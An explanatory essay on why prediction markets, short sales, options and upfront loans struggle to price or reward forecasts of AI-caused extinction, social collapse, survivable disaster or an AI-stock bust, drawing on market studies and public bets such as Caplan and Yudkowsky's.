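# Why markets struggle to reward bets on AI catastrophe or collapse

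## How a market turns a belief into a price, and four ways AI could go wrong

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events, such as an election, a monthly inflation figure or a football match. People can also make money in stock and options markets by foreseeing changes in the value of companies before others, so economists have long read market prices as forecasts. In 2007 Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and other scholars argued that prediction markets could improve public and private decisions. By 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket together handled billions of dollars of bets a month, according to a review in the magazine Asterisk (2026).

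Some people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause a catastrophe, in the worst case the death of everyone. Others expect the boom in AI companies to end in a crash. Both groups are often told to bet on it if they really believe it. People who say this assume that a market can pay someone who bets on disaster and turns out to be right. Whether it can depends on the disaster and the kind of bet.

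### A contract that pays one dollar

The simplest bet is a yes/no contract, which pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, a law firm's guide, gives the example of a contract on more than 8 inches of snow falling in New York on a certain day. One trader pays 75 cents for "yes" and another pays 25 cents for "no". When 10 inches fall, the "yes" trader collects $1 and the "no" trader loses the 25 cents. Because the price lies between 0 and $1, people read it as a probability. CME Group's *Start trading Prediction Markets*, a beginners' page from a US exchange operator, equates a price of 5 cents with a chance of about 5%.

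Suppose a forecaster thinks some AI disaster has a 20% chance of happening, and the "yes" contract on it costs 3 cents. Over a hundred bets like this one, she would expect to spend $3 and collect $20, an average gain of 17 cents per contract. That is more than five times her stake, so she buys.

Her buying moves the price. Other traders post offers, each with a price and a quantity, and a buyer takes the cheapest first. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers or Takers*, analysed more than 300,000 prices from Kalshi, the first federally licensed prediction market in the United States. In one of their examples a buyer could get only $33.60 worth of contracts on an inflation figure at 32 cents and had to pay 33 cents for more. Suppose that 1,000 contracts on the AI disaster are on sale at 3 cents, another 1,000 at 4 cents, and so on upwards. The forecaster gains on average from any contract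 that costs less than 20 cents. She therefore buys everything up to 19 cents, spends $1,870 on 17,000 contracts, and leaves the price at 19. (Kalshi's fee in the years that Bürgi and colleagues cover was 7 cents × p × (1 − p) per contract, where p is the price in dollars. It would have stopped her at 18 cents, since at 19 the fee exceeds the one cent of expected gain.)

Some other traders will raise their estimates when they see this. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) explains that in the standard models, a large order moves the price because nobody else can rule out that the buyer knows something. Others will think she is wrong and sell to her, which pushes the price back down. Where the price settles depends on how much money is on each side.

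That is also why a 3-cent price need not mean that the average trader believes 3%. Bürgi and colleagues summarise a 2006 result by the economist Charles Manski for traders who do not mind risk and put all their wealth on the side they prefer. At a price p, their average belief can lie anywhere from p² to 2p − p². Every "yes" needs a matching "no", so at 3 cents the buyers of "yes" supply 3% of the money and the buyers of "no" supply 97%. If wealth is unrelated to belief, then 3% of traders think the event likelier than the price implies and 97% think it less likely. The average belief is lowest, at 0.09%, if the 3% have beliefs just above the price and everyone else is at zero. It is highest, at 5.91%, if the 3% are certain and everyone else is just below the price. So many others may share the forecaster's 20% estimate while the price stays at 3 cents. In later models with more cautious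 traders and symmetric beliefs, the price does equal the average belief, but only for one particular attitude to risk.

Market prices predict outcomes fairly well where informed people bother to trade. Gomez-Cram, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, describes research on 1.7 million Polymarket accounts. About 3% of them earned steady profits and were responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the eventual outcome. The majority did most of the trading but did not make prices more accurate, and its losses paid the informed few. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) gives the exact share as 3.14%, across 210,322 markets and $13.76 billion of trades. In the 2024 national presidential race, *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found every market-based forecaster more accurate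 than every model built on polls. Kalshi's markets on individual House districts did worse. They ran for six days and drew little money, so an informed trader had little to gain from them.

*Crowds Believe in You* (2026) cites a more direct test, an experiment on Manifold, where people bet play money. Random trades shifted prices for weeks, and the shifts were larger in markets with fewer traders. A wrong price is corrected only if someone who knows better is willing to trade against it.

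The forecaster should also ask whether she knows better than the market. Bürgi and colleagues found that people who bought Kalshi contracts for under 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. If that average held at exactly 3 cents, such events would happen little more than 1% of the time, so the price would already be too high. However, their prices come from the last ten days before a market closed, so they are a weak guide to a contract about AI that runs for years. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that how closely prices match outcomes varies with the topic, the time left and the size of the trades.

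Cheap contracts sometimes pay out. Asterisk describes a December 2021 Kalshi contract on whether German COVID cases would pass 35,000 in a given week. A week before the Omicron variant hit, it traded at 3%, and it paid out. Kalshi's COVID markets averaged only $8,000 each, which gave few people much reason to get that price right.

### Collateral, leverage, short positions and puts

Collateral is money or property that a trader hands over as security for what she may owe. In the usual yes/no contract, the two sides together put up the full dollar that the winner receives, 3 cents from the forecaster and 97 cents from the seller, so neither can fail to pay. Tupikova (2026), in *Kalshi Asks the CFTC to Let Institutions Trade Event Contracts on Margin*, reports that Kalshi's clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers, asked the US derivatives regulator to let a few large traders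 post less than the full amount on some contracts.

A trader uses leverage when she borrows money to hold a position larger than her own capital. The SEC's *Understanding Margin Accounts*, a bulletin from the US securities regulator, describes an investor who buys a $50 share with $25 of her own and $25 from her broker. If the share rises to $75, she doubles her money. If it falls to $15, she loses her $25 and still owes her broker $10 plus interest.

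Brokers protect themselves with the margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral after a position has lost value. In an example from the same bulletin, an investor borrows half the cost of $16,000 worth of shares, and the shares fall to $12,000, leaving her with a stake of $4,000. If her broker requires a stake of 40% of the current value, or $4,800, it can demand the missing $800. FINRA's *Know What Triggers a Margin Call*, from the body that oversees US brokers, warns that a broker may raise its requirement without notice and may sell a customer's holdings without asking her.

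Those rules matter to anyone betting on a fall because short selling, the traditional way to do it, requires a margin account. The trader borrows a share, sells it, and hopes to buy it back for less. In an example from the SEC's *An Introduction to Short Sales*, she sells at $60. If the price drops to $40 she makes $20, and if it climbs to $80 she loses $20. Her possible loss has no limit because the share price can keep rising. She also pays interest on the loan and passes any dividends on to the lender. Suppose the broker holds the $60 from the sale and another $30 of her own money as collateral. At $80, buying the share back would use up all but $10 of that $90, and a margin call could force her to close the position even if the company later fails.

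A put option avoids that danger. It gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price until a set date. The SEC's *An Introduction to Options* gives the example of a share trading at $72 and a $220 put that lets its owner sell 100 shares at $70 each until a date in December. If the share drops to $60 two weeks later, the put is worth $1,020. If the share is at $75 on the last day, the put is worth nothing and the buyer loses her $220, the most she can lose.

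To decide whether to buy this put, the forecaster must estimate how far the share could fall as well as how likely a fall is. Say she thinks there is a 20% chance that the share will be at $60 on the last day, and that otherwise it will end above $70. The put would then pay $1,000 one time in five, or $200 on average, and she would be paying $220 for it. If she thinks the share would fall to $40 instead, with the same 20% chance, the average payoff is $600 and the put is a bargain. With a yes/no contract, she would only have to estimate how likely the event is by a certain date.

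### Four outcomes and the bets that fit them

"AI doom" can mean at least four things, and the forecaster would need a different trade for each.

**Extinction** would leave nobody to collect or spend a winning bet. An extinction contract would pay a fixed sum, say one dollar, if humanity is wiped out by a stated date. If the forecaster puts extinction at 20% and the contract costs 3 cents, the earlier arithmetic still gives an expected gain of 17 cents, but it counts a dollar that she can never receive. She loses her 3 cents if humanity survives and gains nothing if it does not. The contract's price reflects its state price, meaning what people pay today for one dollar delivered only in that outcome. That dollar is worth nothing, however likely extinction is, because nobody would be left to receive it. Shorts and puts have the same problem, since she could not collect their gains either.

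**Social collapse** is an outcome in which people survive but courts, exchanges or money stop working. A winning contract is useful only if all three still work, because it is a claim on an exchange, payable in a currency and enforceable in court. Someone who expects collapse is better off storing food or buying tools. These purchases may help her a great deal, but nobody could infer the probability of an AI disaster from their prices.

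In a **survivable AI disaster**, AI causes great harm but markets and contracts still function. An example would be an AI-run attack that cut off a region's electricity for a month. The yes/no contract works in this case, and the forecaster who paid 3 cents collects her dollar. Betting against shares works less well, because she would also have to guess which companies suffer. The firm that built the AI might face ruinous lawsuits while firms that sell security software prosper.

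An **AI bust** is a large fall in the value of AI companies while the economy and markets still function. Short positions, puts and yes/no contracts all suit this outcome. On October 10, 2026, Polymarket traders gave the AI bubble a 6% chance of bursting by the end of the year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026).

People also make such bets privately. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus agreed that Marcus would pay $25,000 if the market crashed by the end of 2026 and that Remmelt would pay $5,000 if it did not. Those stakes imply a crash probability of 16.67%, so a person who put it at 20% would expect to gain $1,000 on Remmelt's side. They count it as a crash if two of three things happen: OpenAI's annual revenue falls below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's falls below $400 million, or Nvidia's data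 centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in a quarter. Because all three tests concern revenue, a put on Nvidia could pay well while Remmelt lost the bet, if Nvidia's shares halved but its sales held up.

A bust can also happen without AI hurting anyone. It may come because AI disappoints, whereas most people who fear extinction expect AI to become extremely powerful. Few existing contracts cover either a bust or extinction. Asterisk found dozens of AI markets with $25 million of trading on which laboratory would have the top model on a given date.

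### Three conditions for paying a correct forecaster

A market rewards a forecaster for being right only if she can collect her payoff and the payoff is worth having. These conditions are separate because the marginal utility of money, the value of one more dollar to its owner, changes with circumstances. She might value an extra dollar more than she does today if a disaster destroyed her house, but less if it emptied the shops.

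Her expected gain must also exceed the holding cost, which is everything she pays or gives up while she waits. If her 3 cents could earn 4% a year elsewhere, they would grow to about 4.4 cents in ten years. That hardly matters to someone who expects 20 cents on average from the contract. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 4% expects only 4 cents, so she would rather leave the money in the bank, although she too thinks the price is too low.

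The position must also last until the outcome is known. A fully paid yes/no contract does so if its deadline is late enough. But a put can expire a month before the crash, and a short position lasts only as long as its owner can meet the margin calls.

| Outcome | Bet | Collectable and worth having? | Gain above holding cost? | Survives until the outcome is known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Extinction contract | No | No, the gain is zero | Makes no difference |
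| Social collapse | "Yes" contract | Doubtful | Seldom | Doubtful, the exchange may close |
| Survivable AI disaster | "Yes" contract | Usually | If her estimate is far above the price or the wait is short | Yes, if fully paid and the deadline is late enough |
| AI bust | Puts or a short position | Yes | Depends on timing | Puts until they expire, shorts while she can meet margin calls |

Real forecasts usually mix these outcomes. Suppose the forecaster's 20% for "an AI disaster" consists of 5% for extinction, 5% for social collapse and 10% for a disaster that leaves the exchange running. A contract that covers all three can pay her only in the last case, so it is worth about 10 cents to her, and she stops buying at that price. Even with unlimited money, she would not push the price to 20 cents.

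## Why the price of an extinction contract says nothing about its probability

A forecaster who gives extinction a 20% chance should not pay even 3 cents for a contract that pays her a dollar once everyone is dead. The price would not rise even a little as traders' fears grew, so no one could infer their beliefs from it. This follows from what a dollar in any particular future is worth today.

### What a dollar is worth in each outcome

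Economists often assume that satisfaction grows with the logarithm of spending, so each doubling adds the same amount. A person's marginal utility of money is then one divided by her spending. For a woman who spends $50,000 a year, an extra dollar would do twice as much good if she spent only $25,000.

Offer her a contract that pays $1 next year if some event happens, and suppose she gives the event a 5% chance. Buying it costs her the price times the marginal utility of money today. In return she gets a 5% chance of a dollar, which she values at the marginal utility of money in that outcome. She also multiplies by a discount factor slightly below one, because she would rather have good things sooner. The most she would pay is the price at which the two sides are equal:

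price = discount factor × probability × (marginal utility of money in the outcome ÷ marginal utility of money today)

An investor's state price for an event is the most she would pay now for a dollar delivered only if the event happens. Suppose she gives the event a 5% probability. If it is a slump that halves her spending, a dollar would then be worth twice as much to her as it is now, so she would pay up to 5% × 2, or 10 cents, before discounting. If it is instead an AI breakthrough that makes her ten times richer, a dollar would be worth a tenth as much, and she would pay up to half a cent. The first price is twenty times the second, although the probability is the same. With a discount factor of 0.98, the prices are 9.8 and 0.49 cents.

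If all other traders are in her position and share her belief, these are also the market prices, since nobody would pay more or sell for less. (On an exchange where one "yes" and one "no" always cost $1 together, the slump contract costs 10 ÷ (10 + 95), or 9.5 cents, and the boom contract about 0.52 cents.) An outsider who knows that the slump would halve spending can undo the distortion by dividing the 10 cents by two, which gives the 5% probability.

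The formula gives very high prices for severe disasters that leave survivors, because people with almost nothing value an extra dollar highly. If spending fell by 99%, a dollar would be worth a hundred times as much, and the contract on that 5% event would cost 84 cents on the exchange, provided it still paid. After extinction, the marginal utility of money is zero. The price of an extinction contract is therefore its probability times zero, which is zero whether the probability is 1% or 99%, so the outsider cannot work out the probability from the price.

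In a January 2024 discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one commenter suggested adjusting play money for time, so that a bet on 2050 would tie up less of it now. Another asked whether inflation would be infinite if AI killed everyone, and what anyone could give him then that would be worth as much as $50 today.

### Why sellers ignore the probability too

Since nobody who reasons this way would buy, the price depends on the lowest amount sellers will accept. Selling a "yes" at 5 cents amounts to buying a "no" at 95 cents, which pays $1 if humanity still exists at the deadline. The seller could instead put the money into a safe government bond that, say, costs 96 cents and pays $1 on the same date.

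In a bet on an ordinary event, the bond has an advantage over "no" contracts because it pays whatever happens. Someone who gives a flood a 20% chance expects to get back 84 cents for each dollar she puts into "no" contracts at 95 cents, and $1.04 for each dollar in the bond, so she keeps the bond. Extinction removes that advantage because neither owner would be alive to collect. The table therefore counts only the dollars an investor could expect to receive while alive, per dollar invested.

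| Her probability of extinction | Bond at 96 cents | "No" at 95 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.031 | $1.042 |
| 20% | $0.833 | $0.842 |
| 60% | $0.417 | $0.421 |

The "no" returns about 1% more than the bond in every row. So someone who thinks humanity will probably be dead by the deadline is as willing to sell the extinction contract at 5 cents as someone who thinks the idea is absurd. The bond and the "no" are each worth the discount factor times (1 − probability of extinction) times the same ratio of marginal utilities, so the probability cancels when a trader divides one value by the other.

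Traders keep selling the "yes" until the "no" costs as much as the bond, 96 cents, which leaves the "yes" at 4 cents. Those 4 cents are the interest traders give up over the year because the exchange pays none on the money it holds. If it did pay interest, the price would fall to zero. A growing fear of extinction might make people less willing to save in any form, but it would affect the bond and the "no" equally.

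A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, argued that prediction markets would systematically underestimate threats to humanity's existence because nobody could collect the payoff. That is right if a contract costs 4 cents and the true risk is 20%, but the same price is an overestimate if the true risk is 1%. Nobody can work out from the price alone how far it is from the true risk.

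### Testing the premises

The argument assumes that a payout is worthless to a trader who dies. That is false for most bets on death. People buy life insurance, for example, because they care about those they leave behind. Extinction leaves no one behind, so the assumption holds as long as the contract pays only if everyone is dead. One Manifold market on extinction before 2030 counts only biological humans. Its creator, jack, pointed out that if everyone had moved their minds into computers, the market would resolve "yes" and the winners could collect, so a trader could buy "yes" as a bet on mind uploading.

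Extinction might take months, and a holder could sell her contract at a profit while it was happening. Suppose she gives extinction a 20% chance, thinks one extinction in ten would be slow and visible enough for this, and expects to sell for 50 cents. Her expected proceeds are 20% × 10% × 50, or 1 cent. She would also be spending her life savings in those months, perhaps at ten times her usual rate, so by the logarithmic rule each dollar would be worth a tenth as much to her and the 1 cent shrinks to 0.1. She would also need a buyer, who would have to find another buyer in turn, and the last one would get nothing. Traders who foresee this will not pay 50 cents, so she can get that price only if someone else makes a mistake.

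Some bets are openly about other people's opinions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects AI to kill everyone, has a Manifold market on AI doom that closes before anyone can know the answer, so traders gain or lose only as its price moves. Another Manifold user, Metastable, added a side market on whether that price would be higher in the third quarter of 2026 than in September 2023, when it was 21%. In June 2026 traders gave this a 12% chance. People can win such bets and spend the winnings, but they do so by predicting other traders' opinions.

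The risk that the exchange fails hardly matters to the buyer of a "yes", who would be dead when the contract paid out even if the exchange survived and paid every debt. It does matter to the seller, because the exchange might fail while humanity carries on. If she thinks there is a 2% chance of that, a "no" is worth only 98% of the bond to her, or about 94.1 cents, and the "yes" price settles near 5.9 cents. Her worry about the exchange's finances has raised the "yes" price by almost half. The commenter on Overcoming Bias made the general point that a prediction market cannot be used to judge the risk of its own bankruptcy or of a terrorist destroying its servers.

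Finally, people may care about more than their own winnings. The creator of Manifold's *If humanity survives this century* market argued that forecasters already have a very strong reason to be accurate when accuracy might help save everyone. A rich person who expects extinction might therefore buy extinction contracts as a public warning. But the sellers in the table would gladly take her money regardless of their own beliefs. The price would reflect how much she was willing to spend while she kept buying, then drop back to 4 cents once she stopped.

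### Whether prices were ever probabilities

The idea of inferring beliefs from betting prices is older than prediction markets. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed measuring a person's probabilities by the bets she would accept. He knew that a rich person and a poor person might treat the same bet differently, but argued that this hardly matters when the stakes are small.

Small stakes alone don't make a bettor's price equal her probability, as Kadane and Winkler (1987) showed in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*. De Finetti had counted only the bet, but they counted everything that affects the bettor's fortune. They added the condition that her fortune apart from the bet must be independent of the event. The woman facing a slump doesn't meet this condition, so she offers 10 cents at a probability of 5% even if the stake is one dollar.

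*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler, 1988; reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) compares three ways to get an expert to reveal her probability for an event: a score for accuracy, a note that pays if the event happens, and a lottery. All three work if she values every dollar equally. If she doesn't, the lottery still works if she has no other stake in the event, but the score and the note need both that condition and payments close to zero.

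The lottery is the most robust of the three. In its usual form, the expert chooses between a prize if the event happens and the same prize with some known chance, and the experimenter adjusts that chance until the expert is indifferent. If the event is extinction, she cannot enjoy the prize from the first option. She prefers any lottery with a chance above zero, so she is indifferent only at zero. An expert who values every dollar equally while she is alive would give the same answer, because the prize is worthless to her once she is dead.

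Manski's *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2005) models trade among people with different beliefs, and implies that a wide range of average beliefs can produce a 3-cent price. The traders in the model maximise the dollars they expect to receive, ignoring whether they will be alive to spend them. If they took that into account, nobody would buy a "yes" on extinction at any positive price, and the price would be zero.

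The sharpest reply to Manski came from Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*. They assume logarithmic utility and show that a trader then buys this many contracts:

contracts = wealth × (belief − price) ÷ (price × (1 − price))

A trader with $10,000 who believes the probability is 20% and sees a price of 3 cents would buy about 58,400 contracts for $1,753. Because demand rises linearly with belief, purchases and sales balance at a price equal to traders' average belief, provided that wealth and belief are unrelated. For other common attitudes to risk, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that the price was usually within a percentage point of the average belief when opinions were moderately spread out, with the largest gaps at prices near $0 and $1. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush cost 55 cents, while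 polls found that 62% of people thought he was more likely to win. Every distribution of beliefs that Wolfers and Zitzewitz fitted to those two numbers had an average close to 55%.

Inferring traders' average belief from their individual demands requires that the event affect their wealth only through the prediction market. Extinction breaks this condition. A trader deciding how many extinction contracts to buy can plan only for the outcome in which she survives and the contracts pay nothing. Each contract she buys makes her poorer in that outcome, so her best choice is to sell whether she thinks the probability of extinction is 20% or 90%. Since her demand doesn't depend on her belief, it can't be used to infer the average belief.

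*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), an economist's post on the blog Marginal Revolution, offers another defence of prediction markets against Manski. It objects that nobody had claimed prices were average beliefs, only that they were good predictors, perhaps the best available. That defence is sound for elections and inflation figures, where anyone can check how accurate past prices were. There can never be such a record for extinction.

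### Track records that only survivors can keep

Forecasts of extinction can only be scored if humanity survives, so the scores always favor people who predicted no extinction. Suppose extinction has a 5% chance of happening in each of the next thirty years, and every January one forecaster says 5% and another says 0%. Humanity has about a 21% chance of surviving all thirty years. If it does, the second forecaster will have been right every year, and any scoring system will rank her first. In the other 79% of cases, the first forecaster's warning will have come true, but nobody will be left to score it.

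A weather forecaster who gives a 5% chance of rain can show that it rained on about one in twenty of those days. Nobody can test extinction forecasts this way. Manifold says its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability, but that figure must come from questions people survived to settle, so it doesn't show how accurate its extinction forecasts are.

Thirty years without extinction may be evidence that the risk was low, since survival that long is nearly five times as likely if the risk was zero as if it was 5% a year. Philosophers disagree on whether survivors can reason this way, because they could not have observed any other outcome. Even if they can, they would have the same evidence if nobody had made forecasts.

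Selection also undermines the scores that forecasting websites use to reward honesty. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* begins with a naive rule that gives a forecaster a score equal to the probability she put on what actually happened. If she believes 80%, she expects a higher score from saying 100%, so the rule encourages exaggeration. Metaculus instead uses the logarithm of that probability. This rule is "proper", meaning that she does best on average by reporting what she believes. With belief b and report r, her expected score is b × log(r) + (1 − b) × log(1 − r), which is highest when r equals b. But no one will ever receive log(r), the score if extinction happens. The score if it doesn't, log(1 − r), is highest when r is zero, so a proper rule rewards every forecaster for saying 0%.

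Some Manifold users have tried to get around this by asking survivors to judge the risk in hindsight. In Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100* market, the creator promises to poll experts in 2100, superintelligences included, on what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI destroying humanity, or worse, before 2075. It stood at 38% with 17 traders. (One of them asked how it should be settled if the creator was dead.)

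Estimates of extinction risk made in hindsight are biased because only worlds that survive can make them. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 90% risk of extinction, or safe, with a 10% risk. The right estimate in 2023 is then 50%, but nine in ten of the worlds that survive are safe. If experts in 2100 can tell which kind of world they live in, nine in ten will estimate the risk at 10% and the rest at 90%, for an average of 18%. A trader who is paid only if she survives should therefore pay 18 cents for a contract that settles at the experts' estimate, although the risk in 2023 was 50%.

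### Extinction questions on Manifold and Metaculus

The most frequently quoted numbers come from these two sites. On Manifold, James Dillard's market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100 stood at 14% in June 2026, with 814 traders. Its listed volume of $4.2 million is play money. At 14%, a "no" bet costs 86 and pays 100 in 2100 if humanity survives, a return of about 0.2% a year. Hardly anyone would wait 74 years for that, so sellers have little reason to push the price down, and under the cancelling argument buyers have no reason to push it up.

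The price of an extinction contract reflects only opinion. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists several such markets, including one on how AI would kill everyone if it did and one on whether an AI that wiped out humanity would then settle the relevant markets correctly. A commenter called the listed markets "mana-weighted polls", after Manifold's play currency.

Jack, who created the market on extinction before 2030, wrote that the usual strength of prediction markets, the reward for accuracy, turns "into a negative" here. He intended the market to pay "yes" if nobody was alive, but said he could not promise to do so.

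Metaculus takes no bets, but its forecasters build up a score and a public record. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) stood at 1% in October 2025, with about 1,800 forecasters. In the same discussion on Astral Codex Ten, someone writing on Metaculus's behalf said that where extinction biases the incentives, "we encourage forecasters to predict their true beliefs". Many probably do, since a score due in 2100 gives them little reason to lie. But then the 1% is effectively a survey answer. In January 2025, Metaculus showed a range of 0.1% to 8% around it, so even typical forecasters differed by up to a factor of eighty.

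The forecasts on Manifold and Metaculus also contradict each other. Extinction caused by AI cannot be more likely than extinction from all causes, yet Manifold's figure for the first is fourteen times Metaculus's figure for the second. The readings are eight months apart, but neither forecast changes quickly. Metaculus's own figures are also hard to reconcile. Another of its questions, which lbiii opened in 2024 as *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, stood at 2% with 76 forecasters. That is compatible with 1% for extinction only if humanity survived until 2100 in about half or more of such collapses.

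Jack made a similar calculation for the current decade. He multiplied Metaculus forecasts for the arrival of advanced AI, for a bad outcome, and for the death of everyone if most people died, and got 3.6%. He thought the true product would be higher because the steps are correlated. At the time, Metaculus's forecast for extinction by 2100 from any cause was 1.4%. Traders would profit from a mismatch like that in an election market until it disappeared, but they can't profit from correcting one about extinction.

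### Nuclear war and the trade that never clears

Traders faced this problem long before AI. Art Cashin, a longtime floor trader at the New York Stock Exchange, gives an example in *Cashin on the Cuban Missile Crisis / North Korea* (2017). In October 1962, when he was 18, a rumour spread near the closing bell that Russia had launched its missiles, and share prices dived. Cashin tried to sell but failed. Jack, an older trader in silver stocks, told him that when you hear the missiles are flying, you buy, because if you are wrong "the trade will never clear".

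If a share falls from $100 to $90 on the rumour and returns to $100 when the rumour proves false, a buyer who lives gains $10 and a short seller who lives loses $10. If the missiles are real, neither trade matters to either of them. Jack's advice is therefore equally good at a 10% or a 90% chance of war, by the same cancelling argument as before.

Cashin told the story differently at other times. In the version that Benzinga reports, he asks his boss why anyone would buy if the world is ending, and the boss answers that the world never ends. That is a different and worse reason to buy, because no trader could have seen the world end.

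But if everyone on the floor had agreed with Jack, prices would not have dived. Panic explains some of the selling, but some sellers also had good reason to want cash, because nuclear war is not the same as extinction. A crisis that stopped short of war could still have hurt company profits, and even after a war, people far from the targets would have been alive and short of money.

For the same reason, the price of a contract on nuclear war would be above zero but still a poor guide to the chance of war. Suppose that war would halve the spending of anyone who survived to collect, so that a dollar would be worth twice as much to them. One trader puts the chance of war at 5% but thinks the exchange would pay out in only one war in ten. She would pay 5% × 10% × 2, or 1 cent. Another also puts the chance at 5% but thinks the exchange would pay out in half of all wars, so he would pay 5 cents.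 A third puts the chance at only 1%, but expects a regional war that would leave the exchange untouched. He would pay 2 cents, twice as much as the first trader, though he thinks war is only a fifth as likely.

The commenters on Overcoming Bias disagreed about whether betting on near misses could solve this problem. One argued that for every event that could end humanity, there are many near misses to bet on. Another replied that a runaway AI might give no warning, and that even for nuclear war it is hard to infer the chance of the event from the number of near misses. The Soviet naval officer Vasily Arkhipov is often credited with preventing a nuclear launch in October 1962. A contract on a clash at sea that month could have paid its winners. But a trader would have needed to know how often such clashes lead to full nuclear war to estimate its probability from the contract's price, and nobody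 could have made money by knowing that.

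## Bets in which the person who expects doom is paid first

An extinction contract cannot reward its buyer because she would be dead when it paid. An upfront bet is meant to avoid this problem. Someone who thinks humanity will survive first pays the person who expects doom, and she repays a larger sum later if the world is still there.

The economist Garett Jones suggested such a bet in 2012. *Betting on bad futures* (2012), a forum post about his idea, gives an example in which Alice expects the world to end in a year and Bob does not. Bob gives Alice money today, and she enjoys it for a year. If the world survives, she repays it with interest, plus a penalty for being wrong.

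### Caplan's $100

The best-known upfront bet is between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Bryan Caplan, an economist who finds the fear of extinction by AI fanciful. Caplan (2017) published the terms after sending Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the terms, the world has not ended if there are still biological humans on the Earth's surface. Caplan also wins if someone deliberately ends the world with an AI under human control, but he could not collect. For that reason, he wrote, he would happily have offered the same odds on the end of the world from any cause.

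The bet is weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's beliefs than its fame suggests, because he warned readers that it did not necessarily reflect a strong conviction of his own. In a comment on the post, he said he had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, one against the program AlphaGo beating Lee Sedol at Go and one against Donald Trump winning the presidency. Caplan, meanwhile, kept winning his bets. Yudkowsky wanted to exploit that streak by giving Caplan a stake in the world's survival.

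### Why the bet is a loan

In a comment on Caplan's post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. Doubling money in 13 years requires a real (after-inflation) return of about 5.5% a year (2^(1/13) − 1). Caplan described the bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, because at that rate he could have doubled his money without Yudkowsky.

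Caplan's opinion about AI therefore hardly matters to his side of the deal. If he could otherwise earn 2% a year above inflation, his $100 would grow to $129 by 2030, while Yudkowsky would pay him $200 if he keeps his promise. The probability of doom cancels out of this comparison, as it did for the sellers of extinction contracts, so Caplan does better by lending to Yudkowsky whether he thinks that probability is 0% or 90%.

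For the borrower, the probability can matter. Suppose that if she were certain the world would survive, she would borrow at any rate up to r a year above inflation. A dollar today is then worth as much to her as (1 + r)^T dollars that she must repay in T years. The bet asks her to repay k dollars for every dollar she receives, but only if the world survives. If she puts the chance of doom at q, she expects to repay (1 − q) × k. She breaks even when this equals (1 + r)^T, which gives

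break-even probability of doom = 1 − (1 + r)^T ÷ k

Yudkowsky's terms are k = 2 and T = 13. At r = 2%, (1 + r)^T is 1.29 and the break-even probability is about 35%. It falls to 17% at r = 4% and to zero at 5.5%, so someone who wanted a loan at 5.5% anyway would accept the bet even if she thought doom was impossible.

However, the 35% applies only to someone who cannot get a loan at 2%. If a bank offered her one, she would owe it $129 in 2030 instead of $200 to Caplan, and the bank could not collect after doom either. The bank loan is better for her even if she is 99% sure that the world will end.

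A commenter on Caplan's post, entirelyuseless, described an older bet. He paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and Yudkowsky owes him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI that is not aligned with human interests and the world is not destroyed. If nobody ever builds such an AI, Yudkowsky owes nothing, whereas he would still have to repay a bank loan. Leaving interest aside, Yudkowsky can expect to profit if he thinks the chance of such an AI arriving and sparing the world is below 1%. He could think so because he expects the AI to be deadly or because he doubts that it will arrive. If he thought its arrival was 80% likely and bet purely for profit, that would imply he gave humanity at most a 1.25% chance of surviving it.

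### Later bets on AI doom

Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports the campaign group PauseAI, has made at least three upfront bets. The largest is with Vasco Grilo, who puts the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year. Grilo (2024) says in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* that he gave €10,000 to PauseAI at Colbourn's request. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses.

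The next year, bruce (2025) reported giving $5,000 to PauseAI US in *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*. Colbourn promised $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation, provided that more than a billion biological humans are alive on each date. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) describes paying Colbourn $250 for a promise of $500, adjusted for inflation, on 1 January 2030.

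| Bet | Paid first | Owed if the world survives | Real interest per year | Break-even chance of doom at r = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 in January 2030 | 5.5% | 35% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 in January 2028 | 21% | 46% |
| bruce and Colbourn, 2025 | $5,000 | $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028 | 21% | 30% to 53%, depending on when doom comes |
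| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 in January 2030 | At least 19% | 46% |

Caplan pointed out that he would now double his money in less than four years, compared with almost thirteen in the first bet. He also argued that anyone who fears AI should prefer the new terms, because AI has advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected. That depends on how much their fear has grown. At r = 2%, the 2017 bet breaks even at a risk of doom of about 3.3% a year, and the 2026 bet at about 14%.

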